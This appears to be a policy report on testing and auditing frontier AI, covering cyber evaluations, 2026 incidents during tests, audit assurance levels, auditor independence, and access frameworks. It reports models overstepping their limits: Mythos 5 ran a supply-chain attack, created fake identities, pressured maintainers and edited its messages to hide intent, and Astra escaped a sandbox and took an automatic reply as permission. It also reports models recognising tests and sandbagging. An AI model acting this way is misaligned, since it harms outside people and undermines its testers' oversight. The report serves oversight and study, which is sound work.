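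The perfect score is less alarming than it looks because the test conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no security team was watching the network. A router error also let the models pose as computers already inside the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But its deputy technology chief thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

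The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its success rate on this range is probably above 74 per cent. We can't infer from this how much harder a network would have to be to stop it, and a better model could not score higher on this test.

The same problem affects time horizons, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Using METR's method on its own cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months or so. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the doubling had sped up. To estimate a horizon, testers need tasks that the model often fails. If the longest task in a test set would take an expert ten hours and the model completes nearly everything,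 testers can tell that its horizon is long but have little basis for saying whether it is twelve hours or a hundred.

Some harder tests still distinguish between models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and completed none at the highest level. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Testers can keep ahead by writing harder tasks, but Zero Energy took five months to build and was solved the first time UK AISI tested these models on it.

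### Findings that changed a release

In one documented case, test results changed how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra before release. In OpenAI's tests, the model attacked a web browser, escaped the sealed environment meant to contain it and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework.

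While still investigating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests. It also specified that the safeguards, both during development and before deployment, had to stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks and stop the model from taking unauthorised actions of its own.

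OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially dangerous. UK AISI credits some of the improvement in safeguards to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

These cases are some evidence against the complaint that nobody acts on red-teaming, but they also show how much depends on the developer. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the "critical" rating, wrote the definition of "critical", and decided when its new safeguards were good enough to let people use the model.

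### Damage done during tests

In 2026 some tests caused harm. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. A set-up mistake had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). One of the Claude models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Breaches also occurred in Irregular's tests of Meta and Google models.

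UK AISI's own incident is the best documented. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. When it reviewed the records, it found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, all between 25 and 28 July.

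The most serious was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created false identities and used them to pressure one volunteer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious programs.

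A volunteer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that preventing it had depended on people being vigilant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), so the other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43 (21 per cent). The comparison is weaker than these rates suggest because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so one unusual decision could have inflated Mythos 5's total.

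UK AISI had created some of the conditions for this. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI's account of the incident. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error is only part of the explanation.

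Nobody was looking for this behaviour, and UK AISI discovered it because a general security alarm went off three days after it began. The institute stopped the tests within an hour, but monitoring designed for the evaluation might have blocked the first attempt. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that a second outside testing organisation had also found models trying to compromise external systems, sometimes successfully.

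### Repeating the attack in a simulation

UK AISI then used what it had learned from such incidents to test later models more safely. It gave OpenAI's models a cyber task in a simulation it had built with imitation internet targets, and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities and used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

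Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated that as approval, even when its written reasoning showed that it suspected the reply was automatic. UK AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack, according to Help Net Security. So unclear instructions cannot explain all of its behaviour.

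OpenAI nevertheless reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing evidence that included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be correct, because a model may behave well in ordinary programming and badly on a hard security problem with its filters off. A single score for good behaviour, averaged over mostly ordinary work, could hide the bad behaviour on security problems.

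The harder problem in interpreting the result is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its simulation, since Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the environment was artificial. The true rate would be higher than 29.2 per cent if the model behaved better because it expected someone to be watching, and lower if it attacked more freely because it believed nobody could be hurt.

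The July incident does not show which is more likely. UK AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional exercise. In one experimental OpenAI training run, a model recognised tests in 2 to 20.6 per cent of cases. Even a low rate can matter if the model recognises tests for rare and serious misbehaviour more often than it recognises other tests.

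Models can also hide their abilities. UK AISI confirmed that some will deliberately do badly on a test when told to, in ways that are hard to detect. As of late 2025, it had not found a model doing this without being told to.

A simulation built from an earlier failure can show whether a new model repeats that failure, but, as UK AISI acknowledged, it gives little warning of kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. UK AISI called the discovery of new failures an urgent and open technical question.

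### How to contain a test

UK AISI drew three lessons from July. Evaluators should have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and should limit it to what the task requires. They need monitoring that can detect and block unauthorised actions during the test. They should also assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and restrict in advance what it could do in that case. The institute had accepted open internet access for earlier models because it judged the risk small, and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as models improved.

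These lessons matter more than writing better instructions, though that is important too. Faulty set-ups contributed to both Anthropic's breaches and UK AISI's. Months later, after UK AISI had tightened its security, the router error in Zero Energy gave the models access that the designers had not intended. The error distorted the result but endangered nobody outside, because UK AISI had disabled internet access in every run. Testers will keep making such mistakes, so they need a second barrier that holds when the first is misconfigured.

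But containment makes some tests less realistic. Human attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for an attacker. UK AISI's simulated internet restores some of that realism, but any flaw in the imitation gives the model another clue that it is in a test. Fine-grained controls are a compromise that lets an agent download an approved tool from the real internet but stops it from sending messages to strangers. They take more work, and testers with only days before a release may not have time to build them from scratch.

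Testers' own security also needs checking. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside partners running higher-risk evaluations of Astra. UK AISI said it intended to have METR independently review its incident, although the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope.

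## What a frontier AI audit examines and how much assurance it gives

A frontier AI audit examines models and the decisions developers constantly make about them, such as who may use an unreleased model, who may copy it and what must happen before a launch. A similar decision was one cause of UK AISI's July incident. The institute had chosen to keep allowing agents open internet access, which no test of Mythos 5 could have uncovered.

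### Verification and evaluation

Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. "Evaluation" here includes judging a company's procedures as well as testing its models.

Verifying a claim means answering a factual question. If Norrland, the invented developer, says that two managers must approve every release, the auditor can check whether two managers approved N5. To evaluate the rule, she has to decide whether two managers are enough, which requires a standard. A company that claims very little could easily pass an audit limited to verification. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing its system.

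The auditor must come from outside the company, so an internal audit department does not qualify, even if it works separately from the product teams. The scheme is designed for developers that keep their models' weights private, and only part of it suits models that anyone can download.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still be wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it represented the whole.

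A frontier AI developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the best-known product may correctly report that it is well controlled and miss a more dangerous model. A single model can also behave differently once engineers relax a filter or connect a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them inside software that carries out many actions in sequence.

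A company may guard its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the computers that store its model weights less protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

The auditor examines a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and the software around them. Computing power that the company can't account for may have gone into an unannounced training run, or the company may keep poor records. Governance covers who makes decisions, how staff respond to incidents and whether people feel able to raise problems. Examining governance also helps the auditor decide how far to trust a document, since she can find out who wrote it and what pressure they were under.

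### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and emergent social phenomena. They do not compare auditing with red-teaming in each category, but the records an auditor can read suggest what she could add to red-teaming.

A red team can show that someone can bypass a safeguard against misuse, such as cyberattacks or fraud. An auditor can check whether the company notices when real customers do this, and whether versions built for particular customers have weaker protections. In two weeks, testers may never provoke unintended behaviour such as a model permanently deleting important files, but the company's incident records may show that this has happened several times to its own engineers.

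Information security covers the theft of model weights, research or customer data, and the sabotage of models. A red team that attacks a model through its product does not test the building, staff accounts or storage systems that a thief would target.

Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence, psychosis or encouragement of self-harm. Because these harms can develop over months of conversation, a short test is unlikely to reproduce them, but an auditor can read users' complaints and the company's response. According to Brundage and colleagues, California's and New York's laws don't cover them, and the EU's code of practice covers them only partly.

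Brundage and colleagues checked their list of four categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The categories covered every entry that involved frontier AI and significant harm. This is a reasonable test for visible failures, but it can't show whether the list misses problems that companies keep secret. The researchers also deliberately excluded wider changes that no single company causes, such as people losing skills as they rely more on AI.

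### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) rates how much confidence the audit's conclusion warrants, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance about one system. Auditors test several versions through an API, can switch off certain filters and can read the model's written reasoning. They interview key staff, and the company gives them an organisation chart, a few internal documents and signed statements about matters such as training. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. They may find a dangerous capability that standard tests reveal, or a document that plainly contradicts published policy, but they will probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff actually do. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no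 evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

AAL-2 gives moderate assurance, roughly what financial auditors call "reasonable assurance", and extends to the company's wider practices. Auditors get grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that customers receive the same model they examined. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They could report that they reproduced the company's capability results and that it followed its release procedure for this model, but they might miss a secret training run.

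At AAL-3 (high assurance), the audit covers everything the company does. Several auditors have white-box access, may examine any system or decision, and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could state that they can see all major training runs and that computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size. When the stakes are very high, someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat would still want more assurance.

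AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to let auditors confirm that a company has kept to agreed restrictions even if it has tried to evade them. Separate teams inspect sites at short notice, keep records that nobody can alter undetected, and destroy sample hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think it might be needed to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. An evasion method that nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat the audit.

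Brundage and colleagues described their cost estimates as highly uncertain, and their dates for readiness were forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Typical duration | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
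| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

### Why the recommendation stops at AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general because it matches the best existing practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which could be defined as companies that have, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. The newest capabilities are the least understood, so a mistaken audit of these companies could do more damage. AAL-1 also provides little assurance about anything beyond the audited system.

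The recommendation depends heavily on what auditors can currently do. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and they describe frontier developers as under that kind of pressure. Yet audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are unlikely to detect deliberate deception, so a developer could meet the recommended level and still hide something important.

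AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible for three reasons. Auditors cannot reliably verify that a company has shown them everything, since an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. The information they need most is often the company's most sensitive. Auditors would also have to detect important changes almost immediately.

There has been some progress on secrecy. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August pilot by the research institute AVERI on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators and the evaluators' questions hidden from Google. Earlier trials of the method had used only small models that were not commercial products. But an auditor can't use the method to find out whether a company has other models it hasn't disclosed.

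### One security claim at two levels

Suppose Norrland claims to protect N5's weights against theft by outsiders and by any employee acting alone. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor learns almost nothing from testing the model, because the claim is about where Norrland keeps its files and who can copy them. She reads the security policy, which requires two people to approve each copy, and the head of security signs a statement that staff follow it. Norrland also shows her a certificate from a conventional security audit, but Brundage and colleagues note that outside scrutiny of protections for model weights is much less developed than ordinary security auditing.

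She can report that she found no obvious conflict between the claim and the documents Norrland supplied, but she must add that she relied on the company's statement that the controls work.

An AAL-2 audit of the same claim takes several months. Norrland's records show that staff copied the weights 1,000 times in the past year. The auditor picks 60 of these copies at random and finds that four lacked a second approval. In interviews, researchers tell her that approval takes two days, so they keep spare copies on a server meant for experiments. She hires security specialists, who log in with an ordinary researcher's account, reach that server and copy the weights without anyone's help. The claim is false, although the policy and the signed statement had looked satisfactory.

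Norrland closes the server and enforces the rule. A year later, the auditor repeats her checks. This time all 60 sampled copies have two approvals, and the specialists fail to extract the weights in three weeks. She can now report that Norrland followed its rule in the records she sampled and that its defences withstood a specified attack.

She still cannot report that nobody stole the weights. If one of 1,000 copies was a theft, a random sample of 60 had only a 6 per cent chance of including it, and a thief who avoided the logging system would not appear in the records. Sampling finds careless habits well because they recur. But one theft is enough to cause the full harm, and ruling it out would require the complete monitoring that belongs to the higher levels.

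### Borderline cases

An evaluation through the public interface doesn't count as a frontier AI audit, however skilled the evaluators are. They use only public information, so they can't tell whether the public product is representative of the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues still value such evaluations, which are easier to repeat on a large scale because evaluators don't have to negotiate access.

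A government test before release comes closer to an audit. UK AISI and CAISI are separate from the developers and often test model versions that the public can't use. But if they only measure what a model can do, they aren't checking a claim or applying a standard to the company, and their results are evidence that an auditor could use. The same team could carry out an AAL-1 audit by also reviewing the relevant documents and reporting whether the developer's statements about the system were true. It would have to be free from political as well as commercial influence, so the White House's closeness to CAISI's successor matters.

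Verifying that a company has complied with its own framework can catch a broken promise, even if the framework is weak. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens auditors under new state laws to accountants who verify safety protocols and legal compliance. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, such a check is only half of an audit unless the auditor also compares the framework with regulations and good industry practice. An auditor who doesn't make that comparison should say so in the report, because readers may take "compliant" to mean "safe".

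A reviewer permanently placed inside a company can be an auditor if they remain independent of the company and reach conclusions about its claims or practices. Someone who only advises engineers is a consultant. Brundage and colleagues suggest that embedded auditors, with at least as much access as ordinary staff, could provide the continuous monitoring that the higher assurance levels need, and they point to similar arrangements at large financial institutions and American nuclear plants. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

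### The missing standard

Critics can object that there is no agreed standard to audit against. An auditor can confirm that a safety policy exists, that the right people signed it and that staff completed the required forms, but has no accepted way to decide whether the result is safe enough, so the audit certifies only paperwork. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that poorly designed outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk or protect companies more than people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

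Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that there were no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws contained few substantive standards.

The objection does not apply to verification. Whether Norrland's researchers kept unapproved copies of N5 is a question of fact, and the auditor did not need an industry standard to answer it. She also did not rely on paperwork at AAL-2, where interviews and an attempted theft contradicted the documents. The objection is more accurate at AAL-1, where most of the evidence about the company is documents and signed statements.

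Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge whether a company's practices are adequate by drawing on laws, international standards, the company's own commitments and good industry practice, with experts filling the gaps. Two competent auditors could apply these criteria differently, so Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does that, a finding that a practice is "adequate" partly reflects one auditor's opinion.

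*What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, a July 2025 standard for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organisations, includes requirements on independence, access and disclosure of conflicts of interest. In September 2026 California enacted standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government authorises to check AI developers. A separate law created a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the governor's experts had yet to advise on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

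Most of this work concerns who may audit and how they should do it. It doesn't settle how hard a model's weights must be to steal, or how often a safeguard may fail. Brundage and colleagues discuss a proposal for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and let private bodies work out how to meet it. An elected authority would then make the political decision, but someone would still have to turn the acceptable level of risk into tests that an auditor could carry out.

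More detailed rules would not necessarily stop audits from becoming paperwork exercises, because companies that know exactly what an auditor will measure can improve their results without improving safety. Financial auditing has had detailed standards for decades, and American inspectors still criticise auditors for box-ticking. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how government-certified agencies gave top ratings to risky packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks could take their business to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues favour stable, general goals with methods that auditors can update. This suits a fast-changing technology but gives companies more room to look for a lenient auditor.

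### When findings expire

An auditor's finding describes a system as it was when she examined it. Suppose she confirms on Monday that N5's filter blocks linked accounts, and on Thursday an engineer relaxes the filter because it is rejecting too many legitimate customers. Her finding may no longer be true, even though the weights haven't changed. New training, a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or access to another tool can also make a finding outdated.

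Findings about some parts of a company also stay valid longer than findings about others. Replacing a model may invalidate every test of its behaviour without affecting a finding about the company's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A release, a major training run or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and automatic monitoring should cover software settings and behaviour that can change at any time.

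One proposal is for each audit certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use. If one of those conditions changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or be marked for review. There is no agreement yet on what counts as material. A strict rule would have auditors spend their time on trivial updates, while a loose one would let a series of small changes add up to a different system without triggering a review.

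Enforcing either rule depends on knowing that something has changed. Developers often update their systems without giving outside assessors early access. Fingerprinting, in which auditors repeatedly send a model the same requests and compare the patterns in its answers, may reveal large changes to the weights. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether fingerprinting can reliably detect a new system prompt or a different filter, so the auditor may have to rely on the company to tell her about changes like Norrland's.

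## Auditor pay, competence and access

An auditor who relies on a developer for information often relies on it for income too. The usual argument against this arrangement is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who wants another contract and so softens findings the developer would dislike. She could do this without lying, by accepting a narrower scope, making fewer attempts to break in, or describing a serious weakness as an "area for improvement".

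### Testing the argument

The first premise is partly true, because developers choose their auditors but provide only some of their funding. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess frontier AI are generally funded by both philanthropy and payments from developers. Even those that take no fee need the developer's consent, because participation is voluntary. The two sides negotiate a confidential contract, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what is published. Other industries work in much the same way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

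The second premise is also plausible, but wanting more work can make an auditor either more lenient or more rigorous. Companies with something to hide are drawn to an auditor known for leniency, but those that want outsiders to believe them are drawn to one known for rigour. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that leniency often pays better. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

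Frontier AI auditors may worry more about access than about fees. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need good relations with developers to see future models, which may discourage them from publishing awkward findings. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure, because even a non-profit funded entirely by donors would face it.

The third premise is that auditors soften their findings. Testing it requires an independent measurement of what they should have found, which a field experiment on pollution audits in India provided.

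### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

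Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the experiment. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers followed 473 plants through the 2009 and 2010 audits. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

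- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

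Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

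The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The legal limit for those plants was 30 milligrams per litre.

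Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports made plants cleaner where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent are capped.

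Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. Two years was also too short to find out whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

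### What an AI regime could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge every frontier developer and pay auditors a fixed fee that covers thorough work. Without a fixed fee, developers could take the lowest bid and might get the kind of cheap audit that Gujarat's plants had been buying.

Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, whereas frontier AI has a small number of specialist organisations. A lottery might send experts on deception to assess biological risk. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works, and an annual lottery would waste that time. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A public body could, for example, appoint a suitable auditor for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss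 them, which would take the choice away from the developer. That matters more than whether the assignment is random.

Having few clients also threatens an auditor's independence. In other fields, a common test of independence is whether one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients are five frontier developers paying equal fees gets 20 per cent from each, and would need seven such clients to stay below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Paying auditors from a central pool would help more, because no single developer could then withdraw its fee.

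Back-checks work well when two teams can measure the same thing. In Gujarat, the colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors. A second team of AI auditors could rerun a capability test if the developer had kept the exact version of the model. The team could not measure whether a safety board is independent enough, because that is a matter of judgement.

There would also be few audits to sample. If each of five audits a year had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, there would be a 33 per cent chance that none received one. Rechecking a few findings from every audit would be better. At Norrland, the invented developer, a second team could draw a fresh sample of the records of copied model weights and try again to steal the weights. UK AISI might be suitable for this work because it doesn't compete for audit contracts, but the second team would need the same access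 as the first, so more people would see the developer's secrets.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to transfer to AI auditing. It worked because a back-check could measure a plant's pollution fairly accurately. Paying auditors to agree with a second team could penalise one who found a real danger that the second team missed.

### Few audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that when 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, only 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice.

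The law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so these figures do not show that the other employers broke it. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, and *Null Compliance* introduces the term "null compliance" for this situation.

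Employers also had reasons not to publish. The law sets no limit on bias, but an unfavourable audit could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. Such cases can cost far more than the fine for having no audit, which is at most $1,500 a day. Nearly every published audit showed a ratio above 0.8, and American officials traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is lower than that. Auditors may have been lenient, but it is equally possible that employers with bad results didn't publish them, so we can't tell from New York's figures whether payment softened the findings.

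Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog. The city agency responsible for the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the agency. DLA Piper reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

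Frontier AI laws set their thresholds in computation and revenue, so developers have less room to choose whether they are covered. A developer cannot avoid these laws by redescribing how its managers use a model's output. But an auditing law also needs a public list of the companies it covers and the audits they have filed, so that people can see which audits are missing; New York City has no central register of audits.

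### What reform left alone in financial auditing

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private non-profit body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

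An overseer can punish a bad audit afterwards, but companies still choose and pay their auditors and decide whether to rehire them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US financial regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require this.

Germany also had a public audit overseer by 2020, when the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. This failure is a reason not to expect an overseer of AI auditors to solve the payment problem alone. It doesn't show that oversight is useless, since audits that an overseer improved go unreported.

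AEF-1, the standard written by AI evaluation organisations, prohibits payment that depends on the results. This rules out the most direct pressure, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that a harsh report will lose her the next contract.

### What auditors need to see and developers fear losing

An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the developer shows her too little. New York's hiring audits had this weakness, because employers usually rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect its inner workings or training data.

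*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with frontier models. Developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information they need. A taskforce at RUSI, a London defence think tank, produced the framework in consultation with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and developers benefit from a long list of reasons to restrict access, but the taskforce also included people from independent evaluation organisations.

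Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, to set out what an evaluator might see.

| Material | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Final answers and refusals | Word probabilities and full written reasoning | Raw internal activity behind each answer |
| Inside the model | Nothing | Selected internal activity, and permission to retrain the model | All weights, and permission to change anything |
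| Settings | Whatever the developer discloses | System prompts and other settings | The complete configuration, including that of the released product |
| Training and testing | Minimal documentation | Summary information and the developer's test results | Full training data and threat models |
| Computers | Nothing | How the servers that run the model are set up | All hardware and network specifications |

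Hurel and colleagues list seven dangers of giving outsiders access to a model: someone could steal it, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it, learn how to bypass its safeguards, leak information by accident, steal an evaluator's login, or keep access after the work ends. Any of these could help someone use the model as a weapon.

To reduce these dangers, Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security rules. Each evaluator should have only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an intruder will eventually get in. They also divide responsibility for the protections between developers and evaluators.

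On-site review is one way to apply these rules. A few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and nothing leaves the building. The rest of the team, however, must trust their account of the material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the auditor would need some way to check the summary.

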